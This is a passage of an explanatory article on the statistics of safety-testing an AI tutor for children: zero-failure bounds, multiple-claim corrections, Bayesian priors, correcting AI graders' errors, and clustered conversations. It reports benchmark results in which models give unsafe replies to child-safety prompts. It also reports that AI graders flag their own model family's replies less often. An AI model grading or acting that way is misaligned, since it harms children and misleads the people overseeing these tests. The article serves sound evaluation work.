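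KORA reports that Pebble, a product maker using the benchmark, revised its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and ran the benchmark again to check the changes. This is a sensible way to develop a product, as long as the company keeps the conversations it uses for repairs separate from those it uses for certification.

### Fifty-two claims at once

Parents may want to know the failure rate for a particular risk and age range as well as the overall rate. KORA's test of apps covers 26 risks in two age ranges, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, which makes 52 combinations. KORA held four conversations per risk with each app. That is enough to grade apps that often fail, but when none of the four conversations shows harm, the upper bound on the failure rate for that risk is still 53 percent.

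To claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the 52 combinations separately, the tutor's maker would need 2,995 conversations per combination, or 155,740 in total. But each test has a 5 percent chance of a false pass. If the true rate were exactly at the limit in all 52 combinations, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 93 percent.

The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the claims. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so if each claim has an error risk of 0.05/52, the total risk is at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. Each combination then needs ln(0.05/52) / ln(0.999) clean conversations, or about 6,950. The total is about 361,000, more than twice as many as without the correction.

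The company needs the correction if it tests all 52 combinations and advertises the ones that pass, because a parent may rely on any one of those claims. It also needs the correction if it tests 20 versions of the tutor and sells one that passes. But the correction is unnecessary if a retailer will accept the tutor only when all 52 combinations pass. A tutor with an excessive harm rate in any one combination has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that combination, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted.

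However, a tutor with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 in every combination would have only about 1 chance in 6 million of passing all 52 zero-failure tests of 2,995 conversations each. If the retailer allowed five failures in about 10,510 conversations per combination, the same tutor would pass all 52 tests 96 percent of the time, but the total would rise to nearly 547,000 conversations. The company could instead make one claim about harm of any kind, which takes only 2,995 conversations, but that claim could be true even if all the harm fell on one age group or involved one grave risk.

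Corrections can also make a product look safer than it is. *PresenceBench* compared two ways of running its models and found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with one and 1 of 72 with the other. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the two were equally safe, was 0.116. After a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni, it was 0.579. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the gap as a reason for further study, not as proof that one way is less safe. But the interval for the difference ran up to 15.7 percentage points, so a company would be wrong to cite the corrected result as evidence that the two were equally safe. Because a correction makes harm harder to demonstrate, testers looking for harm should also report the raw counts.

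### What a clean result is worth

Kaur used the formula (1 − p)^n to calculate how often testers would find no harm in n conversations with an unsafe model, where p is the probability of harm in each conversation. A company that certifies a model on that result will wrongly certify an unsafe model equally often.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
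|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first three columns match the sizes of real tests. Kaur audited eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1 in 100, but none had the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, can support a limit of 1 in 174 at best. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so the audit covers only the suites' sizes. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse safe requests too often.

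Comparing two models takes even more prompts than certifying one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With only the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent. A company that tests an old and a new tutor on a few hundred prompts each and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether the update made the tutor more harmful.

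Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p, by taking the ratio of the observed result's probabilities under each. With 520 prompts and p at 1 in 1,000, a clean result has a 59 percent chance under the higher rate and a 77 percent chance under the lower one, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3. One harmful output favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. With p at 1 in 10,000, a clean result provides almost no evidence, favouring the lower rate by a factor of 1.03, while one harmful output favours the higher rate by a factor of nearly 2.

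For 520 prompts, a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the harm rate is 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, one failure is more informative. Above it, a clean result is more informative, because a model that often fails would be unlikely to complete the test without a failure. The rate at which the two are equally strong is inversely proportional to the size of the test, so for the tutor's 1,000 conversations it is about 1 in 1,400.

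The exact crossing point depends on the choice to compare p with half of p. Comparing p with a tenth of p would put it at about 1 in 780 for the tutor. Either way, someone worried about a grave harm at 1 in 100,000 should give more weight to one confirmed case than to all the company's clean conversations. One case gives little information about the rate, but it proves that the tutor can produce such a response, a possibility that no number of clean conversations can rule out.

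A test that finds no harm also needs many more prompts if it is meant to persuade a sceptic. If Kaur's rule for release requires the results to shift the odds a hundredfold, then showing that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 would take 9,204 prompts with no harmful responses. That is about three times as many as the ordinary bound requires.

### Bayesian estimates and the dispute over priors

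The zero-event bound uses only the results of the test, but the company may have other evidence, such as data from an earlier version of the tutor. A Bayesian analysis includes this evidence in a *prior*, a probability distribution for the harm rate before the test. The test results then update the prior to give a *posterior*, the distribution after the test.

Statisticians often use a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), as the prior for a rate. This prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen a + b conversations, of which a were harmful. After n conversations with no harm found, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n).

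Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. This makes the new agent look alarming, although there is no particular reason to think it is worse.

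They build a prior by judging that the new agent's expected risk is 0.15 percent, the same as the old agent's, and that there is a 95 percent chance the true risk is below 0.75 percent. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements. Adding 167 patients without a reaction gives Beta(0.042, 194.96), which has a mean of 0.022 percent and a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.11 percent. That bound is about a sixteenth of the one from the rule of three.

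Most of the reduction comes from the prior, which assumes more than the two judgements it matches. It also includes a probability of about two in three that the risk is below 1 in a million. Someone could accept both judgements and still find that far too optimistic. With this prior, the tutor's maker could claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 after about 180 conversations in which no harm was found.

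Statisticians disagree about which prior is neutral. After 1,000 clean conversations, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.30 percent, almost identical to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.19 percent. Beta(0, 0) gives a bound of zero, however few conversations were tested. Winkler and colleagues conclude that none of these priors is neutral when the data contain no events. They also object that the symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50 percent, which is implausible for a contrast agent and presumably for an AI tutor too.

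Priors of the form Beta(1, b) are easier to check because b is the number of imaginary harm-free conversations the company subtracts from the number it must test. With b at 1,000, the tutor needs 1,995 real conversations instead of 2,995. NIST calls the equivalent prior for equipment failures "friendly" because it always shortens the test. In a worked example with a different prior, drawing on engineers' experience shortens a test by 18 percent, from 2,140 hours to 1,756.

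The case for using prior knowledge is strongest when the bound is only one step in a larger calculation. Smith, a co-author, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, while using a prior based on expert advice gave 5.3 percent. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made it look less likely that the illness was real. Similarly, parents who receive an alarm about self-harm could be too quick to dismiss a true one if they assume the highest plausible rate of false alarms.

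An upper bound is also a poor way to compare products. Suppose one tutor had one harmful conversation in 10,000 and another had none in 1,000. The second tutor has the lower observed rate but has had much less testing. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when no event has occurred. That gives 1 in 2,500 for the second tutor, which is higher than the first tutor's 1 in 10,000. But a best estimate isn't enough to certify a product, since the true rate may well be higher.

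The ordinary bound seems the better default for certification, because the company would be choosing the prior and has an interest in the answer. A retailer could reasonably give credit for real conversations with an earlier version if the company shows that the update changed little, but it shouldn't give credit for the company's confidence in its own engineers. A Bayesian analysis doesn't automatically make a flexible stopping rule acceptable either. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors, the Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, are unaffected by such rules only under particular conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

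## Correcting for graders' mistakes

The company's 2,995 clean conversations support a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if its grader makes no mistakes. Real graders miss some harmful outputs and flag some acceptable ones. When harm is rare, a tutor can look dangerous only because of false alarms, or look clean because the grader missed its harmful outputs.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the company runs 100,000 test conversations and 100 of them contain a harmful output, a true rate of 0.1 percent. Its AI grader has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 80 of those conversations and misses 20. Its specificity is 99 percent, so it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 acceptable conversations, or 999. Only about 7 percent of the 1,079 flags are correct, and the apparent harm rate is 1.08 percent, nearly eleven times the true rate.

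OpenAI has the same problem when it searches ChatGPT traffic for unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

A more sensitive grader would barely help the tutor's maker. If it caught all 100 harmful conversations, 9 percent of its flags would be real instead of 7 percent. Specificity matters far more, as the same example shows with sensitivity held at 80 percent:

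| Specificity | False alarms | Apparent harm rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 999 | 1.08% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.18% | 44% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.09% | 89% |

In the last row the apparent rate is slightly too low, because the 20 missed harms outnumber the 10 false alarms. The direction of the error depends on how common harm is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the harm rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For a grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, that rate is about 4.8 percent. Such a grader overstates the harm rate in everyday conversations but understates it on a set of hard prompts where the tutor fails half the time.

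### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the company knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. The flagged rate is the sum of real flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

Solving for the harm rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

harm rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

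For the tutor, this is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00079 / 0.79, which is 0.1 percent.

A small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot, because the top line of the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the 1.079 percent of conversations that the grader flagged and the 1 percent it would flag if nothing were wrong. If the company assumes a specificity of 99.1 percent, the corrected rate is 0.23 percent. If it assumes 98.9 percent, the corrected rate is −0.03 percent, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often gives negative rates in surveys of Covid antibodies, and that researchers treat the test's error rates as certain when they are only estimates.

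Few companies could measure specificity to a tenth of a percentage point. If a company checks the grader on 1,000 acceptable conversations, the standard error is about 0.3 points for the grader's specificity and 0.4 points for the corrected harm rate. The latter is four times the harm rate that the company wants to measure.

Simulation can carry this uncertainty into the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then redrew the sensitivity, the specificity and the sample of scientific papers 10,000 times, applied the correction each time and reported the middle 95 percent of the results. The method is sound, but it can't make an estimate of a rare rate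 precise when the grader was tested on so few items. With 3 false alarms in 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. It converts the limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers the second limit to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the company applies this formula to 100,000 conversations, with a specificity estimated from 1,000 acceptable examples and a sensitivity estimated from 50 harmful ones. To show that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent, the company would need the grader to flag fewer than 0.56 percent of conversations. But the grader flags 1 percent of acceptable ones, so a tutor that never did any harm would almost certainly fail. For that tutor to have an even chance of passing, the company would need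 human labels on about 82,000 acceptable conversations. Feng and colleagues illustrate their test with a limit of 25 percent and acknowledge that its approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes a second weakness of the correction, which fails completely when a grader is as likely to flag acceptable items as harmful ones, because its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is then zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends that testers check this denominator before they trust a corrected result. That is good advice for common outcomes, but the tutor's grader scores 0.79, well above zero, and its corrected rate is still useless.

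Fiedler's warning about reusing a grader's error rates is more relevant to the tutor. In one experiment, the AI model Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. It scored 0.38 on this measure for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the better model look worse, and in the biology test it did so with high apparent confidence. If the company replaces the model behind its tutor, it should measure its grader's error rates again, because the new model may fail in subtler ways that the grader tends to miss.

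### Having people check the flags

The company can avoid most of this instability by having people read all 1,079 flagged conversations. If they reject every false alarm, 80 confirmed harmful conversations remain. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 80 percent gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations in 100,000, and the specificity no longer affects the result. Even if the true sensitivity is anywhere from 66 to 90 percent, the estimate stays between 89 and 121.

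The same approach works when the test finds no harm. A conversation now counts as harmful only if it is harmful and the grader flags it, which happens with probability p × sensitivity. The chance of finding nothing in n conversations is (1 − p × sensitivity)^n, so the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about

3 / (n × sensitivity)

If the grader has 80 percent sensitivity, the company needs about 3,745 conversations with no confirmed harm to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. At 50 percent sensitivity, it needs about 6,000. Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a real harm. If they recognise 95 percent of the harms flagged by a grader with 80 percent sensitivity, the combined sensitivity is 76 percent and the company needs about 3,940 conversations.

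Vets use similar calculations to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. The formulas for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for tests that miss some infections. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* also accounts for false alarms by setting the chance of a positive result at p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

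Disease surveys sometimes tolerate a number of unconfirmed positives instead of retesting them. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how this affects surveys for a tapeworm infection. If the test has a specificity of 98 percent, a survey of 500 can have up to 8 positives and still show, with 99 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent are infected. But a region with no infection would pass that survey only 33 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for a sample of 7,500.

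The tutor's limit is ten times stricter, so the test needs far more conversations if nobody checks the flags. A tutor that never caused harm would then need about 178,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of passing, even if the company knew its grader's specificity exactly. With human review it needs 3,745 conversations, and the reviewers have only about 37 false alarms to read.

### When sensitivity is only an estimate

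The figure of 3,745 assumes that the grader's sensitivity is exactly 80 percent. Suppose the company estimated this by showing the grader 50 conversations known to be harmful, of which it flagged 40. The true sensitivity could be lower, so a cautious company would use a lower confidence bound instead of 80 percent.

With 95 percent confidence, the grader's sensitivity is at least 68.4 percent, which raises the requirement to about 4,380 conversations. But the true sensitivity may be below that bound, and the tutor may have passed the test by luck. Each of these errors has a risk of up to 5 percent, so the combined risk could be as high as 10 percent. A Bonferroni correction keeps the combined risk to at most 5 percent by allowing 2.5 percent for each. The bound on sensitivity then falls to 66.3 percent, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 3.7, and the test needs about 5,565 conversations.

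More validation examples would reduce this number slightly. If the grader caught 400 of 500 harmful examples, the company would need about 4,840 conversations. Finding the extra 450 realistic harmful examples may well cost more than running the 725 test conversations they would save. Improving the grader would reduce the number further. If it caught all 50 of the original examples, about 3,970 conversations would be enough.

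### How to build a validation sample

Before the test, the company should settle the definition of harm and the grader's version, instructions and cut-off. Feng and colleagues stress that anyone choosing between graders should use separate data. If the company chooses a grader using the same examples it uses to measure sensitivity, it will tend to pick one that happened to do well on them, and the measured sensitivity will be too high.

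People then need to read every flagged conversation, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to find harms the grader missed. These missed harms are extremely rare. In the example, 20 of the 98,921 unflagged conversations are harmful, and a reader who samples 1,000 will find no harmful ones 82 percent of the time. That result would leave an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful, or almost 300 missed harms. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, people would have to read 2,995 of them, as many as in a test without an AI grader.

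Seeded examples are the practical way to measure sensitivity. The company mixes conversations it knows to be harmful into the test material, without telling the graders which they are, and counts how many the graders catch. It removes the seeded examples before calculating the tutor's harm rate.

This method can misjudge a grader's sensitivity because someone has to choose the seeds. Imagine a grader that catches 95 percent of blatant harms and 40 percent of subtle ones. If half of the seeds are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 67.5 percent. If 80 percent of the tutor's real harms are subtle, its true sensitivity is 51 percent, and supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,870 conversations instead of 4,440. The company should report sensitivity separately for each kind of harm and take its seeds from real failures where it can. The random sample of unflagged conversations is still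 worth reading because it may reveal a kind of harm nobody thought to seed.

Human readers also make mistakes, so two people should read each flagged, seeded or sampled conversation independently, and a third should settle any disagreement. If each reader catches 90 percent of harms and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 99 percent. But both readers are likely to overlook the same subtle cases, and the share of seeded harms they both miss gives an estimate of how often that happens.

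### Prediction-powered inference

Another family of methods combines a small human-graded sample with a large AI-graded one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the AI's estimate and subtract its average error, which they measure on the human-graded sample:

harm rate = AI's rate in all conversations − (AI's rate − people's rate in the human-graded sample)

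The part in brackets is called the rectifier. The method needs no assumptions about how the AI makes its mistakes, as long as both samples are drawn at random from the same source.

Suppose people grade a random 5,000 of the tutor's 100,000 conversations. On average, they find 5 harmful ones, while the AI grader flags 54. The rectifier is the difference between these two rates, 0.98 percentage points, and subtracting it from the AI grader's rate of 1.08 percent gives the true rate of 0.1 percent. But the 95 percent interval is roughly plus or minus 0.29 points, compared with about plus or minus 0.09 points using only the 5,000 human grades. The interval is wider because the AI grader's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

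A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the AI's grades less weight when they are less informative. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), such methods reduce the number of human grades needed by a fraction roughly equal to R², the share of the variation in people's grades that the AI's grades explain. For the tutor's grader, R² is about 6 percent. It would be 36 percent if the grader's specificity were 99.9 percent, and 71 percent if it were 99.99 percent.

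Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with human grading in the same way. They assume unlimited AI grading and ask when a fixed number of human grades is better used to validate the AI than to measure the harm rate directly. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, validating the AI is better only when the harm rate is between 17 and 83 percent. If both are 99 percent, the lower limit of that range falls to about 1 percent. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the AI would need to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time to be worth using.

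Some recent work improves on the basic correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines estimators that get more precision from the same data, and Fiedler found that PPI++ holds up better than Rogan-Gladen when the grader is poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood. Feng and colleagues note that knowing a plausible range for the grader's error rates makes the estimate more precise. For the tutor, though, the company would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

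Seeded examples also bias prediction-powered inference, because they make harm much more common in the human-graded sample than in real use. If that sample had 50 seeded harms and 950 acceptable conversations, the method would put the tutor's harm rate at about 1.13 percent, about eleven times the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias because it uses only sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common harm is. A company can therefore use seeds to measure sensitivity, but it should keep them out of any sample used for prediction-powered inference.

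A test on credit card fraud shows how such methods perform on real data with rare events. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, a rate close to the tutor's. It repeatedly estimated the fraud rate from labels on 2.5 percent of the transactions, enough to include about 5.6 frauds on average. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.1 percent of the time, both for prediction-powered inference and for plain random sampling. For three methods that let the AI choose which transactions to label, the intervals contained the true rate only 63, 65 and 82 percent of the time.

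Wu and colleagues suspect that the AI's confident mistakes are part of the reason. The AI had given 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent, so these methods seldom selected them for labelling. A sample without them makes the fraud rate look lower, and the estimate more precise, than it really is. In a children's product, the equivalent would be a harmful reply that sounds kind and sensible. An AI grader would confidently pass it, and no person would then read it.

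### CAREBench and its AI graders

*CAREBench*, which the company Handshake AI released in June 2026, shows how well AI graders match parents' judgement on child safety. In four of its twelve risk categories, a child is talking to the AI, for example about self-harm or romantic attachment to a chatbot. In the other eight, someone is trying to use the AI against a child. A language model generated the 500 prompts, and a clinical psychologist and a child-protection practitioner reviewed the prompts in their fields. Each test is one message and one reply in English, and in every case a responsible model should decline or redirect.

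Averaged over three runs, the failure rates were 2.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 7.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 21.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 58.0 percent for GPT-5.4. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 were between 31.9 and 33.6 percent.

A panel of three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe). A reply failed if its weighted average score was 1.7 or more, with Opus's score making up 70 percent of the weight. To check the panel, the researchers collected 1,021 human judgements of replies to 205 prompts. The panel agreed with people 79.6 percent of the time.

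Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Researchers allow for this with *kappa*, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The panel's kappa was 0.55. For comparison, a second parent graded the replies to 30 of the prompts. The two parents agreed 78.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. The panel matched a parent's judgement about as well as another parent did, although 30 prompts are too few to measure this precisely.

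Readers cannot work out the panel's sensitivity or specificity from either figure, and *CAREBench* does not report them, so nobody can correct the benchmark's failure rates. If both were 79.6 percent for every model, the panel would flag at least 20 percent of any model's replies, even a perfectly safe model's. It flagged only 2.3 percent of Claude Fable 5's, so its specificity must be much higher for at least some models. Its specificity is high for flat refusals, since it accepted 99.9 percent of the replies from a dummy model that refused everything, but refusals are much easier to grade than a long, sympathetic reply to a lonely teenager.

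The graders on the panel also flagged replies from their own model family less often. The odds of a flag were about 30 percent lower, after the researchers adjusted for how strict each grader was and how often each model failed. This hardly affected the ranking, but a company that builds its tutor on one of these models should choose a grader from another family.

The large differences in *CAREBench* are probably real, because the ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the weights or left Opus out. The differences among Gemini, Grok and Kimi are too small to mean much. A panel that disagrees with people on a fifth of replies is far too inaccurate, without human review, to provide evidence for a limit such as 1 in 1,000.

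### When people disagree about what is harmful

Everything so far assumes that each response has a correct label, and some responses do. For example, if the definition says the tutor must never help a child hide self-harm from parents, and the tutor explains how to cover the marks, a grader who passes the response has made a mistake. An adjudicator can correct it, and the company can estimate how often such mistakes happen.

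Other cases have no agreed answer. In one *CAREBench* prompt, a young person insists that the chatbot is conscious and loves them. GPT-5.4 replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, gave a crisis number and urged the user to contact a real person, but also offered to keep talking about their drawings. One parent found this acceptable and another did not. Kimi K2 used much more emotional language to deny having a soul and recommend a therapist, and the parents disagreed about that reply too. Their ratings differed because they had different views on how warm a chatbot should be with a child who is already too attached to it, not because either parent was careless.

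Experts also disagree. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but gives no kappa. The percentage is hard to interpret without one, since two clinicians who each rejected a random 20 percent of responses would agree 68 percent of the time.

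Raw agreement between graders is almost meaningless when harm is rare. If two graders each flag 100 of 10,000 conversations and never flag the same one, they still agree on 98 percent of the conversations. A company that reports 98 percent agreement on everyday traffic may therefore have graders who disagree completely about what counts as harmful.

A grader's mistakes make the upper bound less certain, and the company can compensate with more conversations and better validation. But when people disagree about what counts as harm, the tutor has a different harm rate under each definition, and a larger sample only measures each rate more precisely. Suppose three parents read 10,000 of the tutor's conversations. All three object to 2 of them, at least two object to 10, and at least one objects to 40. The upper bounds are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.52 percent, so the claim "below 1 in 1,000" holds only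 if harm is defined as a response that all three parents object to.

Methods for correcting AI graders' mistakes don't resolve disagreements between people about what counts as harm. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes, and Feng and colleagues leave human disagreement to future work. If a company measures its grader's sensitivity against one parent's labels, the result is how often the grader detects what that parent considers harmful.

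The company should therefore decide before the test whose judgement counts and how many objections make a response harmful. For encouragement to self-harm, one objection from a qualified clinician seems enough. Objections from a majority of parents may be a reasonable standard for rudeness or an overly affectionate tone. The company should also publish how the graders split before adjudication, so that stricter parents can see how often the tutor would fail by their standards.

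## Long conversations and heavy users

Suppose the company records 30 conversations between the tutor and each of 100 children, and reviewers find no harm in any of the 3,000. If the conversations were independent, this would support an upper limit of 1 harmful conversation in 1,000. But suppose the tutor responds badly only to children who talk about self-harm, and none of the 100 did. Another 30 conversations with each child would probably be harmless too, and the company still wouldn't know how the tutor responds to children who talk about self-harm.

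### What 100 children can show

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the *design effect*, which Kish introduced in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance from an independent sample of the same size. If each child supplies m conversations, the design effect is about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the variance between people divided by the total variance. If ρ is 0, a harmful conversation with one child doesn't help predict whether that child's other conversations are harmful. If ρ is 1, all of a child's conversations turn out the same way.

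With 30 conversations per child and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Dividing 3,000 by 3.9 gives an *effective sample size* of about 770 independent conversations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.39 percent, almost four times the limit the company wanted to claim.

Recording more conversations with the same children would hardly help. The effective sample can't exceed 1,000, the number of children divided by ρ, even if every child talked to the tutor all year. The company needs more children, and about 390 with 30 conversations each would give an effective sample of 3,000.

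### The bound when the test finds no harm

The design effect measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, but a zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm at all. Kaur therefore calls putting the effective sample size into the usual formula a rough heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

This model gives each child a separate harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution Beta(a, b) with mean p. The correlation fixes the sum of the two parameters, since a + b = 1/ρ − 1. The chance that one child has m harmless conversations is

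b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every harmless conversation makes it more likely that this child is at low risk. To get the bound, the company raises the product to the 100th power, to cover all 100 children, and finds the value of p that makes the result 5 percent.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound from effective sample | Bound from beta-binomial model |
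|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 2,326 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 309 | 0.96% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

Clustering raises both bounds, but the design effect often exaggerates the increase. A child with five harmful conversations adds a lot to the variance, but just one of those conversations is enough for the tutor to fail a zero-failure test. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ at 0.1, the company could support its limit of 1 in 1,000 with 221 children instead of the 390 calculated from the design effect.

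The model's bound also depends on the assumed distribution of risk among children. Suppose about 3 percent of children have a harm rate of roughly 1 in 10 and the rest have a rate of zero. The correlation is still 0.1, but the bound is 0.32 percent instead of 0.22 percent.

A test with no failures can't show which assumption is right or provide an estimate of ρ, because all 3,000 results are the same. Kaur's reporting template allows an upper limit on ρ instead of an estimate. The company might get this limit from an earlier version of the tutor that failed more often, or from milder faults such as confusing explanations, although grave harms may be more clustered than mild ones.

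The company can avoid the problem by making a claim about children rather than about conversations. None of the 100 children had a harmful conversation, so with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 3 percent of such children would have a harmful conversation if each had 30 conversations. This claim requires no assumption about ρ, but 3 percent is a weak limit.

When a test finds harm, the company can resample by child. It draws 100 children at random from the 100 it tested, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and keeps each child's 30 conversations together. It computes the harm rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 95th percentile of the rates as the upper bound. This method doesn't require a model of how risk varies, but it is useless after a test that finds no harm, because every resample also contains none and the bound is zero.

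Formulas that adjust the standard error for clustering are a common alternative, but they are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a significance test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time.

### Repeated prompts and shared templates

Many safety tests involve no children. If the company runs the same prompt many times, the answers to each prompt form a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, with an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

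*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes between two sources of chance in a test, the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers to each question. Repeating a question reduces only the second. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

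The effect of clustering varies widely between tests. Miller found that allowing for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so those questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by 10 percent. Testers should therefore measure the correlation instead of assuming that it is severe or negligible.

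Repeats are still useful for finding failures that occur only some of the time. Suppose a prompt draws a bad response half the time, as one of the Claude 2 prompts roughly did. A single run would miss the problem 50 percent of the time, but five runs would miss it only 3 percent. But for a claim about the tutor's overall failure rate, new situations are more useful than repeats. If the company runs 20 scripts 50 times each, and each script either always goes well or always goes badly, its 1,000 clean conversations amount to 20 trials. The tutor could still fail on up to 14 percent of such scripts.

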